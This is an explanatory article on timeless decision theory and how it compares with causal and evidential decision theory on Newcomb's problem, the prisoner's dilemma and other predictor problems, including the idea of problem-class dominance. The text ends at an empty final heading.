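# Timeless decision theory and whether it dominates causal and evidential decision theory on problems with predictors

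## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. The dispute that followed split decision theory into two schools, causal and evidential. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) proposed timeless decision theory as a better answer to Newcomb's problem and similar problems. Its supporters hold that it does at least as well as both older theories whenever someone predicts the agent's choice, and sometimes better.

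In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and guessed what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this, and she knows that nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

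| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### What a decision theory has to deliver

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) treats a decision theory as a rule that takes a formal description of a problem like this one and returns one of the available actions. Such a rule is a decision procedure. Finding out what the world is like, or how good the predictor is, is a separate task. Two agents can agree on every fact about the boxes and still choose differently, because they follow different procedures.

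Both standard theories start from expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In Yudkowsky's example, someone values vanilla ice cream at 5, chocolate at 10 and going without at 0. She should give up a 90% chance of vanilla (expected utility 4.5) for a 50% chance of chocolate (expected utility 5). From here on, a dollar counts as one unit of utility to keep the arithmetic simple, although most people don't value money this way.

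The weights have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. His mistake is to ignore the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. So he needs the probability of passing *given* that he studies, and probability theory has a ready-made candidate, the conditional probability:

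P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a), provided P(a) is not zero.

This number measures how likely *o* is once one has learned that *a* is true. But *a* can be evidence for *o* without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it doesn't affect the next toss.

### Causal diagrams

To keep evidence and causes apart, Yudkowsky borrows the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another where the first directly affects the second. In Pearl's example the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on; rain and sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet; and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Each node carries probabilities that depend only on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying them together gives the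 probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Someone who sees a wet sidewalk should think rain more likely, but someone who wets it with a bucket should not. Pearl calls the second case an intervention, usually written do(wet). To model it, he cuts every arrow leading into the node, sets the node to its new value, and works out the consequences downstream. In the product above, this removes the factor P(wet | rain, sprinkler) and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention therefore affects how likely the sidewalk is to be slippery, but not how likely it is to have rained.

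### Two formulas

The formulas for evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) each sum over the possible outcomes *o*, where U(o) is the utility of outcome *o*.

EDT: EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | do(a))

The two theories differ only in the probability they assign to an outcome given an act. An evidential agent judges an act *a* by the outcomes she would expect if she learned that she had done *a*, while a causal agent judges it by the outcomes she would expect if she intervened in the causal diagram to set her act to *a*.

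In ordinary life the two questions mostly have the same answer, but the answers can differ even in simple choices. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a sensible woman who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If one *learns* that she took the $1, one should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. If one asks what *would* have happened had she taken the $1, the answer is that she would be $99 worse off.

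CDT can also be formulated without diagrams. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would follow". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this idea in print in 1978 and distinguished the resulting theory from evidential decision theory. Other versions of CDT followed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they make equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions, and they all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

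### The arithmetic

In a diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's state of mind before the game to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. No arrow runs from her act to the contents, but the two together determine her payoff.

An evidential agent leaves the diagram whole. Her act is evidence about her earlier state of mind, and so about the prediction, and so about the money. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then she reckons:

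One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

She takes one box, and it isn't close.

A causal agent cuts the arrow from her state of mind to her act. Nothing now connects the act with the contents of the opaque box, so the chance that it is full is the same whatever she does. Write *p* for that chance:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

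Two boxes come out $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*, so she doesn't even need to know how good the predictor is.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent who can follow her own reasoning will see that she is going to take both boxes, and that the predictor will have foreseen this. With a 90% accurate predictor, she should therefore set *p*, the probability that the opaque box contains the $1,000,000, at about 0.1. She then expects $101,000 from taking both boxes, as an evidential agent would. They disagree only about the act she rejects. She thinks one-boxing would have brought her $100,000, while the evidential agent puts it at $900,000. Similarly, for someone confident that she will take one box, *p* is 0.9 and both theories value that choice at $900,000, but causal decision theory says she would get $1,000 more by taking both. The theories therefore disagree about what the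 rejected act would have brought, and no record of actual payouts, however long, can settle that by itself.

The predictor does not have to be anything like 90% accurate for the theories to part. Let *q* be his accuracy. The evidential value of one box is q × $1,000,000, and the value of two simplifies to (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One box is better when

q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

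which rearranges to 2q − 1 > 0.001, or q > 0.5005. An evidential agent takes one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

| Predictor's accuracy | EDT's value for one box | EDT's value for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave a general formula for the threshold, (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the predictor is better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, the threshold applies to the average of his two accuracies. *r* is larger for someone to whom the first thousand matters a great deal. If she values the thousand at a tenth of the million, the threshold rises to 55%, which is still only slightly better than chance.

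### The case for both boxes

The causal calculation will not persuade anyone who rejects the causal formula, but two-boxers also have an argument that needs no formula. The opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 in the first case, and $1,000 rather than nothing in the second. Taking both is better either way, so the agent should take both.

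The principle behind this is act dominance: one act is better than another if it has a better outcome in every state of the world, provided the choice cannot affect which state holds. Without that condition, the principle would justify the student's excuse for not studying. It would also justify refusing the extortionist in Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*, who will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. She is $10 better off not paying whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, but her decision to pay or refuse determines which happens. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, and most one-boxers accept this.

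The argument for taking both boxes is harder to reject if the agent has a friend who knows what is in the opaque box and wants her to do well. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, uses this example. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent already knows what the advice will be, and she would follow it if she heard it. It seems odd for her to take only the opaque box merely because the friend isn't there.

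A better predictor does not weaken the argument for taking both boxes. Lewis held that taking the thousand is rational however reliable the prediction is, because the agent "would get his million or not regardless of whether he took his thousand." One-boxers reply that the agent wants only money, and that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers accept this but respond that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. After more than fifty years of debate, there is still no consensus.

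Act dominance has critics among two-boxers as well. Spencer and Wells take both boxes but reject the principle, using a case with another predictor, the Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The two boxes always hold $100 between them. If the Frustrater expected her to take A, he put all $100 in B; if he expected B, he put it all in A; if he expected the envelope, he put $50 in each. Under the causal formula, at least one box must therefore be worth $50 or more, so the envelope can never come out best. Yet an agent who takes a box should expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells say that the rational choice is the envelope, which is hard to dispute.

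That is a problem for CDT, but it weakens the case for two-boxing less than one might expect. In Newcomb's problem the agent knows that taking both boxes would in fact pay more, whereas in the Frustrater case she doesn't know which box would pay more. Spencer and Wells drop act dominance and base their argument for two-boxing on this kind of knowledge of what would actually pay most.

### Predictors outside the puzzle

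Newcomb's problem matters even though nobody has met its predictor, because people often guess one another's choices and act on those guesses. A lender judges whether a borrower will repay, and a negotiator judges whether the other side will walk out. A predictive problem is any decision problem in which another agent acts on a prediction of one's choice. The two theories disagree on those predictive problems in which the choice is evidence about the other party's move but does not cause it.

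Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, and he thought such dilemmas "deplorably common in real life". In his version, two people sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or leave it. Each receives a million dollars if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand. Replacing "the other prisoner leaves his thousand" with "the predictor expects me to leave mine" gives Newcomb's problem. The other prisoner serves as the predictor because he is a somewhat similar person in the same predicament. He needn't be very similar, because the problem arises as long as the two choices match with a probability above 50.05%. The order of the choices doesn't matter either, so long as neither influences the other.

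The textbook chapter has a version with prison terms. If both prisoners confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves eight. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that his partner will choose as he does. An evidential agent expects to serve 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if he confesses and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if he stays silent, so he stays silent. A causal agent confesses, since that saves him three years if his partner confesses and one year if his partner doesn't. Two causal agents therefore serve five years each, while two evidential agents serve one year each.

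This does not make EDT the better theory overall. It does worse than CDT in the chewing-gum problem, where an evidential agent gives up a harmless habit because the habit is a symptom of a dangerous gene. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a person could beat both theories by following CDT on some days and EDT on others, but this is not yet a decision procedure because it lacks a rule for choosing between them. The remaining question is whether a single rule can take one box as EDT does, chew the gum as CDT does, and also do well in problems where both theories do badly.

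## How the timeless procedure reaches a decision

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's candidate for that single rule. It keeps the causal diagrams and interventions of CDT, but the agent intervenes on the output of a computation instead of on her physical act. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) says that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is carrying out, including wherever else someone runs or simulates it. This requires that a computation's output can appear in a causal diagram, alongside variables such as rain and sprinklers. Yudkowsky argues that it can, and sometimes must, starting with an example of two calculators.

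### Two calculators

Suppose a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune will each multiply 678 by 987 at five o'clock on Tuesday. Beforehand, an inspector checks every transistor in both and concludes that they work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but someone she trusts has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She should think the two numbers equally likely to appear on each screen. She should also be practically certain that the screens will agree, although no signal could travel between them in time.

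An ordinary causal diagram cannot represent that combination of beliefs. Both machines came from the same factory, so the diagram has an arrow from the factory to each calculator and from each calculator to its screen. Such diagrams satisfy the Markov condition, which says that if neither of two events affects the other, and everything that could have influenced both is already known, learning about one gives no further information about the other. The inspector knows the complete state of both machines. On this diagram, the two screens should therefore be like two separate coin tosses to her, and the chance that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168 should be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

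Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with bets. Someone who accepted the 25% probability would pay up to $25 for a ticket that wins $100 if the screens disagree in this way, but no sensible person would pay even ten cents for it. A second ticket wins $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 *or* Neptune shows 669168. The screens will agree on one of the two numbers, so this ticket is certain to win and $2 is a good price. On the ordinary diagram, it has only a 75% chance of winning and is worth about $1.58.

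Could the diagram simply be missing a physical connection? Altair shows that adding one does not help. In his version, Mayan engineers build a multiplying machine from cords and pegs while cartographers in Song dynasty China automate the abacus, and both groups enter 758439 and 990452. The two civilisations have had no contact for thousands of years. Write s1 and s2 for the physical states of the machines, and o1 and o2 for their outputs (Altair looks only at whether the third digit is odd or even). Let c stand for any hidden physical influence on both machines, as strong as one likes. Multiplying the probability of each node given its parents, and summing over the values of c, gives

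P(o1, o2, s1, s2) = Σ P(o1 | s1) × P(o2 | s2) × P(s1 | c) × P(s2 | c) × P(c)

Neither P(o1 | s1) nor P(o2 | s2) depends on c, so both come out of the sum. What remains inside adds up to P(s1, s2), and dividing by that leaves

P(o1, o2 | s1, s2) = P(o1 | s1) × P(o2 | s2)

For anyone who knows the states of the machines, the outputs are independent again. If that person sees that the third digit on the machine in China is odd, they would still put the chance that the Mayan machine's third digit is even at one half, when it is practically zero.

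The inspector lacks a fact of arithmetic. Suppose instead that someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper and sends them to Mongolia and Neptune in sealed envelopes. Anyone who watched the roll learns nothing by opening an envelope. The inspector, however, has examined everything inside the calculators and can still find out what the one on Neptune will show by looking at the screen of the one in Mongolia.

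Yudkowsky fixes this by giving the product its own node, with an arrow to each screen. Altair calls this a logical node, meaning one that represents the diagram-builder's uncertainty about the result of a particular logical fact. Each screen now has two parents, the state of its own calculator and the product. Seeing 669186 in Mongolia makes the inspector almost certain of the product, from which she can infer what the screen on Neptune will show. The screens keep separate nodes because a calculator can malfunction. If two calculators show 56,088 for 123 × 456 and a third shows 56,086, it is sensible to conclude that the answer is 56,088 and the third calculator is faulty.

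Some statisticians would object that 678 × 987 is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky replies with an unpleasant choice. A gunman will either shoot you if the product is 669186, or shoot you unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, and you must say which. Anyone who hasn't done the multiplication should take her chances with the product, since the coin would kill her about 94% of the time. To make that choice she has to weigh her ignorance of arithmetic against her ignorance of coins on a single scale, which is all that a probability needs to be here. (The product is in fact 669186, so she has chosen well and dies anyway.)

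Yudkowsky claims only that uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, in that the same rules of inference and independence apply to both. An arrow from the product to a screen does not mean that numbers physically act on electrons. The arrows are enough to predict the screens, but not to determine how anyone should act. Yudkowsky points out that one can analyse Newcomb's problem with these diagrams, which he calls timeless decision diagrams, without adopting the timeless decision procedure. For example, a two-boxer could accept every arrow and still intervene on her physical act.

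### Treating a decision as a computation

The procedure also requires the agent to represent her own decision in the diagram as the output of a computation. This is easy to overlook because an intervention cuts the arrows into an act, which makes the act look uncaused. But human decisions do have causes. Medical researchers account for this by using a coin or a random-number program to assign patients to treatments, because a doctor's own choices would depend on what she had noticed about the patients.

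The fact that a decision is a computation rarely matters in ordinary life, but it does matter when the same computation runs in two places. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy him, put the copy in an identical room, and play it a recording that explains Newcomb's problem. They fill the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

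Nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. can affect the box. But he and the copy are performing the same computation on the same input, so, like the calculators, they must give the same answer unless the hardware fails. An observer who knew everything about Andy at 7 a.m. might still be unable to work out what he will do, but she would expect him and the copy to match. She is in the same position as the inspector, so her diagram needs a logical node with arrows to both Andy and the copy.

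The node stands for a computation, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from an algorithm. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, and its output depends on the input. Applying it to 678 gives the computation 678 × 987, which has only one output. Similarly, Andy's general way of deciding is an algorithm, and applying it to these two boxes and this recording is a computation with one output.

Most predictors would not run a copy. A predictor may instead have a shortcut that gives the same answer, like the one Carl Friedrich Gauss supposedly used as a schoolboy to sum the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's own deliberation, Yudkowsky lets the prediction and the choice share a logical node. If it is merely very reliable, he draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches an error rate to it. The arrow points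 that way because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but changing the predictor's method would not affect Andy. Yudkowsky admits that this reasoning is "somewhat ad-hoc", and neither he nor Altair has a general rule for where logical nodes belong.

### The procedure in steps

Yudkowsky's manuscript never states the procedure formally. He postpones the formal version so that he can add steps related to ratifiability, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice should still look best once one has decided on it, and the manuscript ends before he gets to them. Altair's paper and the 2009 post supply the core between them:

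1. Build a causal diagram of the situation, including your own act.
2. Look for nodes that are the results of computations, and group together those that are results of the same computation.
3. Above each group, add a logical node for the unknown result, with an arrow to every member of the group.
4. Find the logical node for the computation you are performing now, in making this decision. Call it L.
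5. Condition on what you know about the starting state of that computation, such as your tastes and beliefs.
6. For each available action, cut any arrows leading into L, set L to that action, and recompute everything downstream.
7. Take the action with the highest expected utility.

In the notation used for the other two theories, with s for the known starting state, the result is:

TDT: EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | do(L = a), s)

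Apart from s, this is the causal formula with the intervention on the logical node instead of the act, so Altair describes the new nodes as an addendum to CDT.

Conditioning on the starting state stops the agent from treating her choice as evidence about herself. In a variant of the chewing-gum problem, a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer. A timeless agent who notices that she likes cigarettes has already taken that evidence about the gene into account, so deciding to smoke gives her no further evidence that she has it. This works only for agents who can inspect their own preferences. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a reply to the computer scientist Gary Drescher, Yudkowsky concedes that an agent who can't do so falls outside the theory as he formulated it.

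The intervention on L is somewhat circular, because L stands for the output of the calculation that uses it. If an agent tried to compute L first, she would have to run the whole procedure inside itself, and then again inside that. With the intervention, she instead supposes each output in turn. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent can refer to her own computation without knowing what it will return, because Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, shows that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

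### Newcomb's problem

Causal diagrams often serve decision theorists as informal sketches, as Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains. Sjölander's remedy is to write an equation for each variable. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation and puts a constant in its place. Sjölander uses this notation to define EDT and CDT, and it suits the timeless diagram just as well. Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time looks like this:

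- L := the output of the agent's computation
- Act := L
- Prediction := L with probability 0.99, otherwise the other option
- Opaque box := full if Prediction is "one box", otherwise empty
- Payoff := the contents of whatever boxes Act takes

A timeless agent replaces the line for L. If she sets L to "one box", her act becomes "one box", the prediction becomes "one box" with probability 0.99, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she sets L to "two boxes", her act becomes "two boxes", the prediction becomes "two boxes" with probability 0.99, and her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box because its expected payoff is higher.

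A causal agent could write down the same five lines, but she would replace only the line for Act. The prediction would then stay the same, and taking two boxes would yield $1,000 more than taking one. The two agents disagree because the arrow from L to Prediction is downstream of the timeless agent's intervention but not of the causal agent's.

A two-boxer will say that the arrow doesn't help, because the predictor filled the box before the agent began to think. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can change what is in the box. He discusses a version by the puzzle writer Martin Gardner in which the box is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large number on it. The agent wins the million if the number is prime, which she cannot change, and the predictor wrote a prime only if he expected her to take one box.

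But Yudkowsky holds that the agent cannot change her decision either. A fixed computation has only one output, so every other output she considers while deliberating is logically impossible, though she doesn't yet know which ones those are. He therefore proposes asking what a choice determines rather than what it changes. The computation's output determines both the act and the prediction, even though both are already settled.

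This removes one objection to the timeless intervention but gives a two-boxer little reason to intervene that way. She can grant that her computation determines the prediction and still insist that she now controls only which boxes she takes. The procedure also requires the agent to reason about what would follow if a fixed computation returned something it doesn't return. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT. They are encouraged that mathematicians reason easily about what would follow if some unproved statement were false. This is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians often suppose a true statement false to derive a contradiction, and a timeless agent has to stop before deriving one.

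### Why this is not evidential decision theory

An evidential agent reasons differently but arrives at the same figures whatever the predictor's accuracy, so it has the same break-even point as the timeless agent, 50.05%.

| | What the agent does with the diagram | Why the prediction moves, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Updates on her act and changes nothing else | Her act is evidence about L, and L about the prediction |
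| CDT | Intervenes on her act | It doesn't |
| TDT | Intervenes on L | The prediction depends on L |

An evidential agent reasons up the arrow from her act to L and then down to the prediction, while a timeless agent starts at L and reasons only downward. In Newcomb's problem, everything that affects the payoff lies below L, so the starting point doesn't change the decision.

Suppose instead that the predictor ignored how people reason and tested them for a gene that inclines its carriers to take one box, and that the agent has no idea whether she carries it. Taking one box could still be good evidence that the box is full, and if the evidence were strong enough, an evidential agent would take one box. But there is now no arrow from L to the prediction, so a timeless agent would find the same chance of a full box whichever output she considered, and she would take both boxes.

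Drescher had a simpler example of the inferences to avoid. Suppose an agent has seven options worth $1 to $7, and has worked out that the best is worth $7. She then considers the $6 option and reasons, "I always take the best option available, so if I take this one it must be worth at least $7." This inference would be sound if she had learned that she took the option, but its conclusion contradicts what she knows about the option's value. Yudkowsky explains in his reply to Drescher that the cut above L rules the inference out. Her reasons for choosing are upstream of L, and she draws no conclusions about anything upstream while she supposes an output.

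The difference can also appear in Newcomb's problem. The evidential formula uses P(o | a), which is undefined when P(a) is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent who is certain she will take both boxes cannot assign a value to taking one, and so takes both. The timeless calculation does not use the probability of the agent's own act, so it values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, whatever she expects to do.

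### The prisoner's dilemma

When the agent faces another person instead of a predictor, she has to work out how far that person's choice depends on her own computation. In Altair's version of the prisoner's dilemma, only the order of the four payoffs matters, so the table uses the numbers 1 to 4 to show what the agent receives.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
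| Defect | 4 | 2 |

The players choose once, in isolation. A causal agent takes the other player's chance of cooperating, *p*, as given. Cooperating is then worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and defecting is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so she defects. Two causal agents therefore get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

A timeless agent draws an arrow from L to her own act, and another from L to the other player's act in case he is running the same computation. Let *r* be the probability that his act matches whichever output she is considering. Then:

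Cooperate: 3r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 2r

Defect: 2r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 2r

Cooperating is better when 1 + 2r > 4 − 2r, that is, when *r* is greater than 0.75.

| Chance of a match (*r*) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With an exact twin, *r* is 1 and she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares describe her as reasoning, roughly, that she and her twin are following the same line of thought, so they will both do whatever it concludes, and she would rather they both cooperated. The case for cooperating with strangers is much less clear. Altair thinks it is often reasonable to expect the other player to make the same choice as you more than half the time, but with these payoffs that isn't enough to justify cooperating.

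It is also easy to misread *r* as a measure of how alike two people are. Altair's diagram has a separate node for each decision procedure that the other player might be following. Suppose there is a probability *t* that he is a timeless agent too. Otherwise he cooperates with some probability *c*, whatever the agent's computation returns. Then:

Cooperate: 3t + (1 − t)(1 + 2c)

Defect: 2t + (1 − t)(2 + 2c)

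The first expression exceeds the second by t − (1 − t), or 2t − 1, so she should cooperate if and only if she thinks it more likely than not that he is running her computation. (If *c* is one half, *t* = 0.5 corresponds to *r* = 0.75, so the two thresholds agree.) The difference doesn't depend on *c*, so the generosity of the other players doesn't affect her choice. The fact that the two of them went to the same college matters only as a reason to think that they decide in the same way.

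If she knows that the other player always cooperates, *t* is 0 and *c* is 1. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 4, so she defects. A timeless agent cooperates only when her choice determines what the other player does, and this player cooperates whatever she chooses.

Altair uses this case to distinguish TDT from some computer programs that resemble it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied programs that read each other's source code before they play, and showed that a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and with no other program. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev found a more flexible program, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Given enough time to search for proofs, it cooperates with itself and can also cooperate with opponents whose code is different. But it also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though defecting against them would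 earn it one more point each time. When Altair wrote, it was an open question whether any program of this kind could match TDT exactly.

### From superrationality to functional decision theory

The oldest part of the theory is the reasoning about twins. In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described "superrational" players, who assume that everyone else in the game is also superrational and will reach the same answer to a symmetrical problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, they compare only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate. Altair names superrationality as the inspiration for TDT. It corresponds to setting *r* to 1 in the calculation above. TDT also covers partial matches and predictors who are not players.

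Drescher defended similar solutions to these problems in his book *Good and Real* (2006). The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn took a different approach that came close to timeless decision theory. He added nodes for an agent's intentions to Pearl's diagrams and treated those intentions as the outputs of deterministic procedures. Altair notes, however, that Spohn's 2003 version did not achieve mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

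Yudkowsky published the main ingredients of TDT in 2009, after Wei Dai, another participant in the online discussion, asked why he hadn't mentioned earlier that his theory was mostly about logical uncertainty. Dai had already responded to Yudkowsky's earlier writing with updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a whole policy from the standpoint she held before observing anything. After reading Yudkowsky's longer explanation of TDT, Drescher called the theory more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own, though he had not yet looked carefully at UDT.

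The 2010 manuscript presents the argument for the theory in more than a hundred pages. Altair wrote his much shorter account as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had issued the manuscript under an earlier name. MIRI (2013) announced the publication of Altair's paper on 19 April of that year. MIRI recommended the paper as the more precise statement of TDT, and the manuscript to anyone who wanted to develop the theory further.

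Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, keeps TDT's central step. An agent intervenes on a variable for the output of her decision function, and everything that depends on that output changes with it. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and say that two physical systems have it when they compute the same function, as two working calculators do when they add the same numbers. The colours of two calculators that both happen to be pink are not related in this way, because if the owner of one had bought a green one instead, the other would still be pink. As in TDT, the agent needs to be given a diagram of these dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to construct one is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

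The LessWrong forum's wiki describes FDT as an attempt to bring TDT and UDT under one heading. Dai declined an invitation to co-author the FDT paper because he had meant UDT to be closer in spirit to EDT, and the paper had moved towards CDT. FDT as published leaves open whether an agent should update on what she sees before she chooses, which is the main difference between TDT and UDT.

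## What it means for one decision procedure to dominate another

Two-boxers say that taking both boxes dominates taking one, and supporters of TDT say that their procedure dominates CDT. Both claims can be true because they use "dominates" in different senses. The first refers to act dominance, which compares two acts open to the same agent in a single problem. The second refers to problem-class dominance, which compares two decision procedures by how well the agents who use them do across a class of problems.

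The longer name comes from Daniel Hintze's *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*, which MIRI published in April 2014. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, Hintze compared EDT, CDT, TDT and UDT1.1, a version of updateless decision theory. The timeline lists two test problems, Parfit's hitchhiker and the curious benefactor. In the first, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he expects her to pay him once she is safe. The timeline tentatively identifies the second with counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks an agent for money after she loses a coin toss. Had she won, the predictor would have rewarded her only if he expected her to pay after losing. Two problems are enough to show that one procedure sometimes earns more than another, but showing that it never earns less requires an argument that covers every problem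 in the class.

### The strict definition

Let K be a class of decision problems. Let V(A, k) be the ex ante expected utility of procedure A on problem k, meaning the payoff that an agent who uses A can expect, reckoned before the problem begins. Then A dominates B on K if

V(A, k) ≥ V(B, k) for every problem k in K, and

V(A, k) > V(B, k) for at least one problem k in K.

This resembles act dominance, with procedures in place of acts and problems in place of states of the world, but the two can favor opposite choices. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates one-boxing as an act. Yet with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, V(TDT, Newcomb) is $990,000 and V(CDT, Newcomb) is $11,000. These results are consistent because act dominance holds the contents of the box fixed, while the two values are for a timeless agent who usually finds a full box and a causal agent who usually finds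 an empty one.

Under problem-class dominance, A fails to dominate B if it earns even a dollar less than B on one problem in K, however much more it earns on the others. This standard leaves many pairs of procedures unranked. For example, if K contains both Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem, neither CDT nor EDT dominates the other, because EDT earns more on the first and CDT earns more on the second. But the standard doesn't require anyone to judge how common or important each problem is. If A dominates B on K, A's average over K is at least as high as B's however the problems are weighted.

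### Before the problem begins

The words "ex ante" make a large difference to V, as a blackmail case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates. An artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can read the agent's source code and predict it perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains all this.

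| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | No letter, loses $150 million | Letter, loses $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | Letter, loses $150 million | No letter, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The definition of V uses the losses an agent can expect before any letter goes out, and at that point a refuser can expect to lose $99.6 million less than a payer. Refusers seldom get the letter, and when they do, it is because the scandal has already happened. If we looked only at agents that had received the letter, paying would look like the better policy, because the payers lost $100 million each and the refusers $150 million each.

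When to start counting payoffs is less obvious. Soares and Fallenstein also discuss a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose a programmer can rewrite the agent after someone has copied it but before the two play. She should make it defect, because the rewrite won't affect the copy, and defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does. If she is writing the program before someone copies it, she should make it cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too, and each will get 2 instead of 1.

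So "before the problem begins" has to mean before the copying, or in Newcomb's problem before the predictor studies the agent. The description of the problem also has to allow for different agents. "Play against your own copy" can be set for any procedure and gives each one a different opponent, whereas "Play against this copy of a causal agent" gives them all the same opponent, who defects, and the best reply is to defect as well. Supporters of TDT use the first kind of description and the early starting point. A causal decision theorist can accept every resulting value of V and still doubt that V measures how rational an agent is.

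### Earning more and doing well

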